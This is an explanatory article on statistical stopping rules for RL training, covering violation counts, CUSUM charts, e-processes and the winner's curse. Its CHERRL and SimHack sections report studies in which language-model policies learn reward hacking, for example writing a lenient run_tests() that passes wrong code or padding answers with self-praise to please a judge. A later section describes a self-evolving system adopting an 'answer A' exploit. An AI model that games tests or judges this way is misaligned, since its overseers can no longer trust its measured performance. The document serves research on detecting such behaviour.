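By the rule of three, if n outputs contain no violations, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is about 3/n. After 300 outputs without a violation, a rate as high as 1% is therefore still plausible. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 outputs without a violation.

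The rule is common in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, recommends it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for side effects.

The same caution applies to training runs, because the rule of three assumes that the detector catches every violation. If it catches only 80%, a count of zero in 300 is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.25%, and if it catches 20%, that bound rises to 5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model judge that checked conversations with agents handling transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If a judge with that catch rate flags 10% of outputs, about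 half could be faulty. The paper calls this an order-of-magnitude illustration, because it measured the catch rate over kinds of fault rather than individual turns of conversation. It concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

A count of zero can even be a sign that the detector has stopped working. A detector with a 2% false-positive rate should flag about six of 300 clean outputs, and would flag none in only about one of 430 such checks. A team that sees no flags should test the detector on a few known violations to confirm that it still catches them.

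### Counting a planted fault

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether a count of violations would have caught it in time. To address this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL with a known fault in the reward.

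The policy was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. One judge model scored each answer against written criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 points if the answer contained a particular feature. The feature was a favoured word or phrase, a friendly tone, praise of the answer itself, or a certain format. The researchers did eight training runs, one for each feature on each of two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

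They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step that met two conditions:

- **Reward gap:** the average reward with the bonus exceeded the average without it by at least 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 points.
- **Prevalence:** at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the highest-scoring answers contained the planted feature, according to fixed text patterns.

Both conditions are effectively counts of answers with the feature. Because the bonus is 0.5 points, an average gap of 0.08 means that the second judge found the feature in 16% of all answers, and a gap of 0.12 means 24%. Each measure was an average over five neighbouring steps to reduce noise.

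The researchers specified 12 pairs of thresholds beforehand, combining each of three gap thresholds with each of four prevalence thresholds. They calculated the onset for every pair, used the most common onset as the main estimate, and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

| Task | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Friendly tone | 68 | 68–79 |
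| Health questions | Favoured phrase | 91 | 91–95 |
| Following instructions | Favoured word | 116 | 115–161 |
| Following instructions | Format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

The choice of threshold hardly mattered when a fault spread suddenly. On the health questions, the onset of the favoured phrase (a closing such as "feel free to ask") varied by at most four steps across all 12 pairs of thresholds. The format spread slowly, and its onset varied by 142 steps. A team that expects a gradual fault should consider more carefully how much of it to tolerate, because a small change in the limit can move the halt by many steps.

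Some ordinary answers in the instruction task already contained the favoured word, so the right baseline was above zero. The planted format was a three-part structure, but the researchers did not count plain lists of three items because many tasks call for them.

No reward hacking appeared in two of the eight runs, one with a bonus for a friendly tone when following instructions and one with a bonus for a format when answering health questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that those features were too rare in these tasks for the policy to discover them within the run. A low count throughout a run therefore does not prove that the reward is sound, and reward hacking could still appear in a longer run with the same reward.

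CHERRL also shows why a count of violations can be useful alongside a general benchmark such as Arena-Hard. The next table compares policies trained on the instruction task with and without a planted preference. IFBench tests instruction following.

| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No planted preference | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Favoured word | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
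| Format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The policy that learned to praise itself lost 9.6 points on IFBench but gained 2 on Arena-Hard. In all six runs with reward hacking, the Arena-Hard score was within about 2 points of that of a policy trained without a planted preference. A stopping rule based on Arena-Hard could have let all six continue, while a count of the planted feature would have shown the problem clearly. But the comparison favours the count, because the researchers knew which feature to look for.

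They also tested detectors that did not know the planted feature. A language model that examined single answers from 16 points in the run raised no alarm in three of the six runs. A friendly closing looks harmless in one answer and is recognizable as a fault only when it appears in a large share of them. An agent that could compare early and late answers and run its own calculations found the hacking in all six runs. With the better of two underlying models, its estimate of the onset fell within the range in four runs and was at most six steps too early in the other two. The agent searched the logs after training, so this is evidence that it can find an unlisted fault, but not that it could have halted the run in time.

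### Forecasting the onset

A stopping rule based on a count of violations during training can halt a run only after violations have appeared. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast, before a run begins, when reward hacking will take over. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's outputs are hacks.

The data come from 325 training runs on programming problems, with models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but did not show the function. The policy could get the full reward by writing its own version that accepted wrong answers. The detector ran the policy's code against hidden tests and checked whether the policy's run_tests() was too lenient. If it was, the output counted as a hack even if the solution was correct, because the policy had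 still tampered with the test.

In another set of runs, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the policy could memorise their answers. A program counted as a hack only if it passed every example and failed all the other tests. Programs that passed some of the other tests went into a separate category, because they might have been flawed attempts to solve the task. A looser definition would have given a higher count and perhaps an earlier onset of hacking.

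SimHack makes its forecast in four steps:

1. Train a small model several times, and record for each problem how often its outputs are correct, hacked or neither.
2. Fit a simulator to these records. It learns how rewarding one kind of output on one problem changes the probabilities on all the others.
3. Measure the same three probabilities for the larger model before its training begins.
4. Simulate the planned run many times, with random variation, and record the onset each time.

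In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and forecast the results of eight training plans for the larger one. The plans varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of outputs per problem. They then trained the larger model ten times on each plan. The forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average.

Real runs of the same plan gave worse predictions. When the researchers used five of the ten runs to predict the median of the other five, the average error was 23.5%, and for one plan it was 44.5%. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so a single pilot run can badly mislead researchers about when hacking will begin.

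The average error makes both methods look slightly better than they probably were. For the plan with the lowest learning rate, both had an error of exactly zero. This would happen if hacking never took over in those runs, because the researchers recorded the last step as the onset in such cases. Without that plan, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs.

### From a forecast to a stopping step

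A stopping rule should use an early onset from the forecast, because a run that stops at the median onset has about a 50% chance of hacking already. Suppose a team simulates its planned run 100 times and the 20th-earliest onset (the 20th percentile) comes at step 150. If the forecast is right, the onset of hacking will come before step 150 in about one run in five. The team could write step 150 into its plan as the last step, or choose step 120 to allow for a 20% error in the forecast.

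SimHack's advantage is much smaller for this use. Deng and colleagues measured errors at the 20th percentile with a score that penalises late forecasts four times as heavily as forecasts that are early by the same amount. The average penalty was 0.079 for SimHack and 0.083 for predictions from five real runs. For a plan with 32 outputs per problem, SimHack's penalty was almost four times that of the real runs. A team with only one plan to test might therefore do just as well with pilot runs, although five runs of the larger model would take about 245 GPU-hours, compared with 133 for SimHack's ten small runs.

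A more basic problem is that half of the outputs are already hacks at the onset, and few teams would want to keep training until the rate was close to that. Deng and colleagues used 50% throughout, but the definition works equally well with a limit of 5%, and the simulator could forecast when the run will reach it. Those forecasts may be less accurate, because chance has more influence while hacks are still rare.

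A forecast also applies only to the plan that the team simulated. Generating more outputs per problem and starting with the easiest problems both tended to make the onset earlier. When the researchers used the simulator to choose better problem orders, the onset in real runs came 96.6% later on average. If a team changes the order after fixing its stopping step, it needs a new forecast.

CHERRL's rewards came from judge models and SimHack's from program tests, not from a reward model fitted to human preferences, so their step numbers and error rates may not carry over to RLHF. The nearest equivalent to a count of violations in RLHF is MOP, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses to measure the share of answers that are unusual. But an unusual answer doesn't necessarily break a rule, so people would have to read those answers before the team could count them as violations.

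To forecast violations in RLHF, a team would need pilot runs in which the same fault appeared and a detector that could recognise it. Until a team has both, a forecast stopping step is best used as the latest point at which to end the run, with violations counted at every check so that the team can stop sooner based on the count.

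## How strict must a threshold be when it is checked many times?

Each check gives a team another chance to catch a bad run, but also another chance to halt a good one by mistake. A threshold strict enough for one check can therefore be far too loose for twenty. Statisticians have developed several corrections, mainly for clinical trials and industrial inspection. Each makes the threshold stricter by requiring stronger evidence to halt a run, so a real fault takes longer to detect.

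### How false alarms add up

Suppose a test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each time it checks a harmless policy, and a team uses it 20 times, on fresh outputs each time. The chance that all 20 checks pass is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the test raises at least one false alarm in 64% of harmless training runs. With five checks, it does so in 23%.

The figure is lower if each check pools all the outputs collected so far, because successive results then resemble each other. The false-alarm rate is then about 25% over 20 checks, but it keeps rising with further checks. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who looks at an ordinary significance test after every new observation is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

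Repeated testing can also make a harmful policy look safe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned on insecure code, calls a checkpoint safe if its difference from a model trained on secure code is not significant at the 5% level. The researchers work backwards from the last checkpoint and keep the first one that passes. If each test had an 80% chance of detecting harm and the tests were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of ten harmful checkpoints passed. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring checkpoints are similar, but repeated testing will still often pass a harmful checkpoint by luck.

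### Dividing the error allowance

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the total allowed chance of a false alarm by the number of checks. To keep that total at 5% over 20 checks, each check is allowed a 0.25% chance. The correction works even if the checks are correlated, because the probability of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities.

Suppose a team tolerates a violation rate of 1%, tests 200 outputs per check and has a perfect detector. If the true rate is 1%, a limit of five violations would give a false alarm at 5.2% of checks, or at least once in about 65% of runs with 20 checks. Correcting for the 20 checks raises the limit to eight, which gives a false alarm in 2% of runs. But if the true rate rises to 3%, the higher limit lowers the chance of detecting the rise at any one check from 72% to 25%. On average, the alarm then comes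 at the fourth check after the rise instead of the first or second.

The team could instead use fewer, larger checks. The next table compares three ways to divide 4,000 outputs among checks over a run of 1,000 steps, with the corrected limit for each. The delay is the average number of steps between a jump in the rate to 3% and the halt, assuming the jump comes at a random moment and the run continues long enough to reach the halt.

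| Checks | Outputs per check | Violations needed to halt | Chance of catching a 3% rate at one check | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 8 | 25% | 172 steps |
| 10 | 400 | 11 | 66% | 102 steps |
| 4 | 1,000 | 19 | 99% | 128 steps |

Twenty small checks are the slowest of the three because each one often misses the fault under the stricter limit. Four large checks almost never miss the fault, but training can continue for 250 steps before the next check. A team therefore has to choose the frequency of checks, the sample size and the threshold together. If it later doubles the number of checks and keeps the old limit, it roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm.

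Clinical trials have a similar problem because researchers check the results several times while patients are still joining. Pocock (1977) and O'Brien and Fleming (1979) designed stopping boundaries for a fixed number of checks. The table gives the significance level that each method requires at each of five evenly spaced checks to keep the total two-sided error rate at 5%.

| Check | Bonferroni | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
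|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's boundary uses the same significance level at every check. That level can be looser than Bonferroni's because tests on overlapping data tend to give false alarms together, which makes the chance of at least one false alarm smaller than the sum of the chances at each check. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires very strong evidence at the first check, but its last check is close to an ordinary test. With five checks, the result at check k must lie more than 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors from the expected value.

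Sequential boundaries assume that the quantity under test stays the same throughout the trial, but training constantly changes the policy. This is a problem even for a boundary that is lenient late in the run, which looks suited to overoptimisation because that also tends to come late. Suppose the violation rate is 1% for 15 checks of 200 outputs and then jumps to 3%. Two checks later, the rate over all outputs is still only 1.2%, because most of them came before the jump. The boundaries also depend on the planned number of checks, so a team can't extend the run under the same rule.

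### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed for a change that begins at an unknown moment. Page introduced it in 1954 for continuous inspection. After each check, the team adds the number of violations to a running sum and subtracts a fixed allowance, but never lets the sum fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + violations − allowance).

The run halts when the sum reaches a limit. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a long clean period from hiding a later fault.

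With 200 outputs per check, a rate of 1% gives two violations on average and a rate of 3% gives six, so four is a reasonable allowance. Suppose the limit is also four, and six checks find 2, 3, 1, 6, 5 and 5 violations. The sum is then 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 4, so the run halts at the sixth check. The corrected limit of eight violations at a single check would not have halted it.

This chart detects a 3% rate after an average of 2.6 checks, compared with 3.9 for the single-check limit. It gives a false alarm in about 3% of harmless runs with 20 checks, compared with 2% for the single-check limit. The chart is faster because it combines moderately bad results that would not stand out individually.

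Zhang and colleagues considered a CUSUM for EvalStop but chose to count successive declines because operators can easily understand how many bad results will end a run. A CUSUM is harder to set up because it needs both an allowance and a limit, which depend on the noise. If the noise is correlated from check to check, for example because the same difficult questions recur, high counts can cluster by chance and the CUSUM will raise more false alarms.

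### E-processes

An e-process measures evidence against a claim as the winnings from repeated bets that it is false. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets at odds that would yield no profit on average if the claim were true, so large winnings are evidence against it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, by Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, describes the theory.

Suppose the claim is that at most 1% of outputs are violations, and the team bets that the rate is 3%. Each output multiplies the stake by its probability under the bet divided by its probability under the claim:

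- A violation multiplies the stake by 0.03/0.01 = 3.
- A clean output multiplies it by 0.97/0.99 ≈ 0.98.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is below 1%, the average is less than 1 and the bet loses money.

The run halts when the stake reaches 20. The limit comes from Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. If a stake starts at 1, never becomes negative and never grows on average, whatever has happened so far, then

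P(the stake ever reaches u) ≤ 1/u.

To see why, imagine 1,000 teams with harmless policies, each of which starts with a stake of 1 and stops betting as soon as its stake reaches 20. The bets make no profit on average, so the stakes should total no more than about 1,000. At most about 50 teams, or 5%, can then have 20 each. The inequality holds however long the betting continues, so a team can check after every output without fixing the number of checks beforehand. In *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ly, Boehm and colleagues recommend e-values, the measure of evidence behind these methods, for experiments researchers want to monitor as data arrive.

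How quickly does the stake grow when the policy really is bad? At a true rate of 3%, its logarithm rises on average by

0.03 ln 3 + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per output. Reaching 20 requires a rise of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 230 outputs at that rate. The real average is somewhat higher, though below 312, because the last violation usually carries the stake past 20.

With the choice of 3%, the stake tends to shrink if the true rate is below about 1.8%, even if the claim is false, so a policy with a rate of 1.5% might never trigger the halt. Zhou and colleagues also test a version that adjusts the bet using earlier results. The guarantee still holds as long as the team sets each bet before it sees the output being bet on. In their experiments, the adjustable bets generally detected faults more often than the fixed ones.

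The same method can test a claim about quality, such as that people prefer the policy's answers to those of an earlier checkpoint at least half the time. The team multiplies the stake by 0.9 after each comparison the policy wins and by 1.1 after each one it loses. If people prefer the policy's answers only 45% of the time, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 600 comparisons.

A team can also run several e-processes at once and divide the 5% among them. With an even split across four kinds of violation, it would halt the run when any e-process reached 80. For a run of known length, these limits are stricter than necessary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a lower limit fitted to calibration data. It catches more faults but has a weaker guarantee, because an unlucky calibration sample can produce a limit that is too low.

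### A fault that begins mid-run

Like a pooled test, a single e-process is slow to detect faults that start late. After 1,000 outputs with a violation rate of exactly 1%, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.0001. If the rate then rises to 3%, the stake must first recover its losses, so halting takes about 930 more outputs instead of 230. This is a serious weakness in RLHF, where faults usually appear after a period of real improvement. Deng and colleagues found that the onset of faults varied greatly even between runs of the same plan.

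The remedy is to start a new bet at every check. Zhou and colleagues divide the initial stake among the possible starting points, which keeps the 5% guarantee. With 20 checks, each bet gets a twentieth of the stake, so the total reaches 20 once any one bet has grown 400-fold, if not sooner. At a true rate of 3%, this takes about 460 outputs after that bet starts, no matter how long the policy performed well before then.

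In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) instead track the largest of the restarted bets, a form of cumulative-sum chart. They use it to halt systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts or instructions without changing the model's weights. They bet against the claim that each proposed revision raises accuracy by at least one percentage point on average, so the bets win when improvement stops.

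On one set of search questions, the rule stopped at round 4 of 40 and saved 91.6% of the tokens. The version it kept answered 82.4% of new questions correctly, against 82.0% for the full run. On a spreadsheet task that was still improving, the rule never stopped the run. On a mathematics benchmark, it stopped at round 8. By round 16, the full run had adopted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, which exploited an uneven distribution of correct answers. The rule avoided this exploit because it had already stopped when the useful improvements ended, not because it detected the exploit.

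A limit of 20 on a single bet keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to at most 5%. Yin and colleagues' limit of 20 guarantees only an average of at least 20 rounds before a false alarm, so one could be quite likely in a healthy run of 20 or more rounds. To keep the chance to 5% over 20 rounds, a team would need a limit of 400, because each of the 20 bets has its own chance of raising a false alarm.

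### Do the assumptions hold in RLHF?

An e-process remains valid when the policy changes, because the bet is fair or unfavourable at every output as long as the current policy's violation rate is at most 1%. The team must fix the policy before drawing the outputs that test it, but can use the results for training afterwards. Khosravi and Huo (2026) rely on this property in *Conformal Selective Acting* to monitor models that continue to learn between rounds.

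Reusing prompts is acceptable only if the claim is about those prompts. If every check uses the whole set, the e-process validly tests the policy's average violation rate on that set, but it can mislead about prompts in general. Suppose the policy always breaks the rule on 1% of all possible prompts and never on the rest. A random set of 200 has a 14% chance of containing at least four prompts from that 1%. The team would then find the same violations at every check, and the stake would reach 20 by the eighth check. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least 14% instead of the intended 5%.

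Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, found a similar gap in real outputs. They sampled Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly on competition mathematics problems and tested whether it gave its favoured answer more than half the time. Averaged over all the problems, it did not, but the test concluded that it did for 24% of individual problems. These conclusions could well be right for those problems, but they are weak evidence about the model in general. The correlation between outputs from the same prompt was 0.48, so even unlimited outputs from one prompt would give only about as much information about the general rate as two independent outputs. For a fixed number of outputs, using a new prompt for each gives the best estimate of that rate.

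Detector errors are the most serious problem, because the e-process tests the rate of flags, not the rate of violations. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of clean outputs would eventually halt every run of a policy that commits no violations, typically after about 1,500 outputs. The team can instead state the claim in terms of flags. If the detector also catches 80% of violations, it flags 2.8% of outputs when the true violation rate is 1%, and 4.3% when the true rate is 3%. Testing 2.8% against 4.3% keeps false alarms to 5%, but the halt takes about 780 outputs instead of 230. The guarantee still fails if the detector's false-positive rate rises as the policy's style changes.

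The 5% guarantee holds again if only violations confirmed by people are counted, provided the reviewers never mistake an acceptable output for a violation. Any violations they miss then only delay the halt. If reviewers catch 80% of violations, the original bet takes about 460 outputs to detect a true violation rate of 3%.

Another way to allow for detector errors is to compare the policy with the starting model. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) gives both models the same prompts, scores their answers and uses a betting-based test of whether the scores differ by more than an agreed tolerance. The comparison largely cancels out mistakes that the detector makes equally often on both models, but not mistakes that become more common as the policy changes.

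### Uses so far

The 2026 literature mostly applies e-processes to models that have finished training. Zhou and colleagues use them to audit systems, including one that extracts social information from clinical notes. Some of their tests reach a conclusion after as few as 20 cases. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) covers choosing settings such as the decoding temperature, which controls how varied a model's answers are.

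In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) study when a model should stop reasoning about a problem. They warn that their guarantee covers the signal they monitor, not the correctness of the answer. Similarly, the 5% guarantee of a stopping rule for training doesn't make the violation count a good measure of harm.

*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) uses a sequential probability ratio test, the classical method from which the bet on violations derives, to end unpromising training runs in an automated search for neural-network designs. Its default setting limits mistaken halts to about 5% of good runs, provided the improvements are approximately normally distributed.

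Khosravi and Huo's study comes closest to RLHF. They studied models that kept learning by reinforcement learning while in use, with rewards from a program that checked the answers. They used an e-process for each of 15 confidence levels to determine which answers the system could release. In 100 tests, the share of released answers that were wrong never exceeded the agreed limit, and the system still released at least half of its answers. The tests replayed outputs from only five training runs in shuffled order, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate runs would be. The method withholds answers rather than halting training, and Khosravi and Huo leave open how to extend it to a checker that makes mistakes.

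No published RLHF run appears to have used an e-process to decide when to stop. A team could first test an e-process on the logs of finished runs, since it needs only the outputs in their original order and a record of which ones broke the rule.

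## What goes wrong when the threshold is chosen after the results are seen?

Corrections for repeated checks work only if the team chose its signal and threshold before it saw any results. A team that chooses later can report the score of the best of many checkpoints, pick a rule because it makes an earlier stop look well timed, or raise a threshold during a run because the rule is about to end it. A fresh test set corrects the best checkpoint's score, but it can't show whether a rule works or undo the effect of a raised threshold.

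### Reporting the best checkpoint's score

Suppose a run has levelled off and the team has saved 20 equally good checkpoints. It tests each on about 600 comparisons, so each measured win rate has a random error with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 win rates will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, making the top-scoring checkpoint look about 3.7 points better than it is. The average overestimate would be 2.3 points with 5 checkpoints and 5.0 points with 100.

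Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines it in public rankings of language models and estimates that selection inflated a score by 0.9 points in one example.

If the checkpoints differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the real share as the variance of true quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise, the same ratio that Gao and colleagues applied to reward-model error. The next table applies this ratio to 20 checkpoints with 2 points of noise.

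| Standard deviation of true quality | Best checkpoint's apparent lead over the average | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.7 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 point | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 2 points | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 8.4 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

Picking the best checkpoint is therefore often sensible, even though its score overstates its performance. The overstatement shrinks if all the checkpoints answer the same questions, because an error they share doesn't affect which one scores highest. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the overstatement in the first row would fall from 3.7 points to 2.6.

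The same selection can make a healthy run look overoptimised. When a run's true quality is flat, the best of 20 checkpoints still scores 3.7 points above the last one on average, so a chart that marks the best checkpoint seems to show a decline that never happened. *SOTA or Luck?* points out that scores near the top of a ranking tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. If a low score triggered the halt, the best score is likely too high and the last too low, and both errors exaggerate the apparent fall.

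Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. The selection works the same way as in RLHF, although the model's weights never change. In a preregistered study, the final score on the selection questions exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On one task, sorting customers' banking queries, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

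Testing the starting and final versions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, so a team needs several hundred fresh questions to confirm a small improvement.

The team must also use those questions only once. If it dislikes the result and picks another checkpoint, it is selecting on the test set too.

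Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh data corrects its score but doesn't improve the choice. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, picks its checkpoint by a fixed rule on one set of questions and reports results on separate benchmarks, so a lucky score during selection doesn't inflate the reported results. But the selection score is the training reward calculated on new questions, so a checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge could still be selected.

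### Fitting a rule to a past halt

A team that stopped a run on instinct may later look for a rule that would have stopped it at the same point. Suppose a rule that responds only to noise has a 15% chance of stopping the run within one check of where the team did. The team tries three metrics, three patience values and four cut-offs, which makes 36 rules. If their results were independent, there would be a 99.7% chance that at least one rule came that close. In practice the rules overlap, but even if they amount to only ten independent ones, the chance is 80%.

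Choosing the threshold after seeing the results makes the rule look more accurate than it is, by an amount that depends on how many alternatives the team tried. Readers can't correct for this if the team reports only the threshold it chose. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem in CHERRL by reporting the range of onsets across all 12 of their threshold pairs. For one planted fault, that range covered 142 steps.

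The choice of metric can matter even more. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to predict how widely posts would spread on social media. A model that predicted whether a post would receive at least 10 reposts was right almost 100% of the time, mainly because few posts receive that many. A model that predicted the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and leave out the second.

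A team that chooses a stopping rule after seeing the results has to test it on new training runs, since even runs of the same plan can differ greatly. New test questions aren't enough, because they only give new measurements of the same checkpoints, and a rule fitted to one run's fluctuations will still fit that run.

Passing a test on one new run is still weak evidence for a rule, because the noise rule in the example would pass 15% of the time. It would pass on both of two new runs about 2% of the time. False alarms are harder to rule out, because a false-alarm rate as high as 26% is still plausible after ten harmless runs without one.

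### Raising a threshold during a run

Suppose a team plans to stop a run when a check of 200 outputs finds at least eight violations, a limit corrected for 20 checks. If the run's violation rate is 3%, it will stop after about four checks on average. But if the count reaches eight and the team decides the limit was too strict and raises it to ten, the chance of stopping at each later check falls from 25% to 8%, and the run continues for another 12 checks on average. If the team then raises the limit to 12, the next alarm takes a further 54 checks on average, which is longer than most runs would last. If the team always moves the limit just above the latest count, the rule will never stop the run.

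If a team chooses the threshold after seeing the results, the error rates it calculated for its stopping rule no longer hold. The choice also biases the outcome toward longer training, because a team has little reason to raise the threshold unless the rule is about to stop the run.

If 100 of 1,000 runs develop the fault with at least ten checks left, the original limit halts about 95 of them. If it also halts 2% of the 900 harmless runs, that adds 18 false alarms, so about five alarms in six are real. A team that raised the limit after every alarm would therefore usually be letting a faulty run continue. If faults were much rarer, most alarms would be false, but a team could work that out before the run and set the limit accordingly.

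A fresh test set can show how good the final policy is, but it can't restore the rule's error rates or recover the computing time, and it comes too late to prevent a harmful policy from being trained. The original threshold has to stay on record so that others can see when the run would have ended.

Nobody seems to have measured how often RLHF teams choose the threshold after seeing the results. The nearest guidance is for reporting clinical trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that researchers who take unplanned looks at early data run a high risk of stopping when the results are extreme by chance. It asks them to report why a trial stopped early, who made the decision and what part the funder played.

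### The record in psychology and medicine

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how far ordinary choices about data and analysis can mislead. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After making some of these choices without disclosing them, they obtained a statistically significant result that the Beatles song had made its listeners almost a year and a half younger.

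They then simulated 15,000 experiments for each of several kinds of choice. The standard design had two groups of 20 people and no real difference between them, so a test that involved none of these choices would show a significant difference 5% of the time.

| What the researcher may do | Share of experiments with a false positive |
|---|---|
| Test two outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first test finds nothing | 7.7% |
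| Adjust for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Run three groups and drop one, or not | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

In further simulations, a researcher started with 10 people per group and tested for significance, then kept adding one person to each group and retesting until the result was significant or each group had 50 people. This gave a false positive 22% of the time. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at the results.

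Most of these choices have a counterpart in RLHF, where a team can switch metrics, train for longer or leave out a run with an awkward result. The percentages don't carry over, because they depend on the sample sizes and on how closely the outcomes are related. But the simulations show that several small freedoms together can distort results far more than any one of them. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, warn that machine-learning researchers can make the same mistake by choosing a performance metric or dataset after seeing the results.

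In medicine, a 2010 analysis by Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that stopped early because a treatment seemed to work with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that did not stop early. The relative risk, meaning the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was on average 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials. If the other trials found that a treatment reduced deaths by 20%, the stopped ones would typically have found a reduction of about 43%. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit when pooled. *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, a letter to the journal JAMA, called the analysis's conclusions invalid.

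These figures need careful reading because sorting trials by whether they stopped early also sorts them by luck. Trials stop early because their results look good, so the less lucky ones end up in the comparison group. *Reflections on meta analyses involving trials stopped early* (2013), a review of the dispute, agrees that trials stopped early overestimate benefits on average, sometimes greatly. But it concludes that pooling all trials of a treatment leads to only trivial overestimates if their stopping rules were appropriate.

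The difference in the 2010 analysis did not depend on whether a trial had a formal stopping rule. A rule fixed in advance limits how often a useless treatment passes, but the estimate when the trial stops can still be too favourable. Likewise, an RLHF team that follows its stopping rule exactly still needs a fresh test of the checkpoint it keeps.

Incomplete reporting makes the medical evidence harder to interpret. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, an earlier review of 143 such trials, found that 48 did not report whether a stopping rule had informed the decision to stop.

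RLHF runs usually stop because the results look bad, so they more closely resemble trials stopped for futility, when a treatment seems unlikely to work. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* describes calculations in which such trials could substantially underestimate the treatment's effect. Similarly, a policy is probably somewhat better than the score that halted its run suggests.

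The comparison with medicine fails in other ways. A trial normally assumes that the treatment's effect stays the same, while a policy changes throughout training, so a late fall in its score may be real. Researchers also can't repeat a trial on the same patients, but an RLHF team can test a saved checkpoint on as many new questions as its budget allows, which makes a misleading score far easier to correct. Judging the stopping rule itself, however, requires many complete runs, which the team usually can't afford.

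### The case for preregistration

Van Miltenburg and colleagues want language researchers to mark clearly which parts of their work are exploratory (looking for patterns) and which are confirmatory (testing a pattern they have already named). Exploratory work needs no registration. Researchers without a plan make many decisions in response to the data, each of which seems like common sense at the time. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers in the main archive of language-processing research that mentioned preregistration.

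Hu and Tang's exploratory runs had suggested that selecting on 16 questions made a system worse at the banking task. They registered this as a prediction and tested it with eight new runs. Four of the eight lost accuracy, and the average loss was too small to distinguish from chance. They reported that the earlier finding had not replicated. They also disclosed that they had archived their analysis script ten minutes late, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished.

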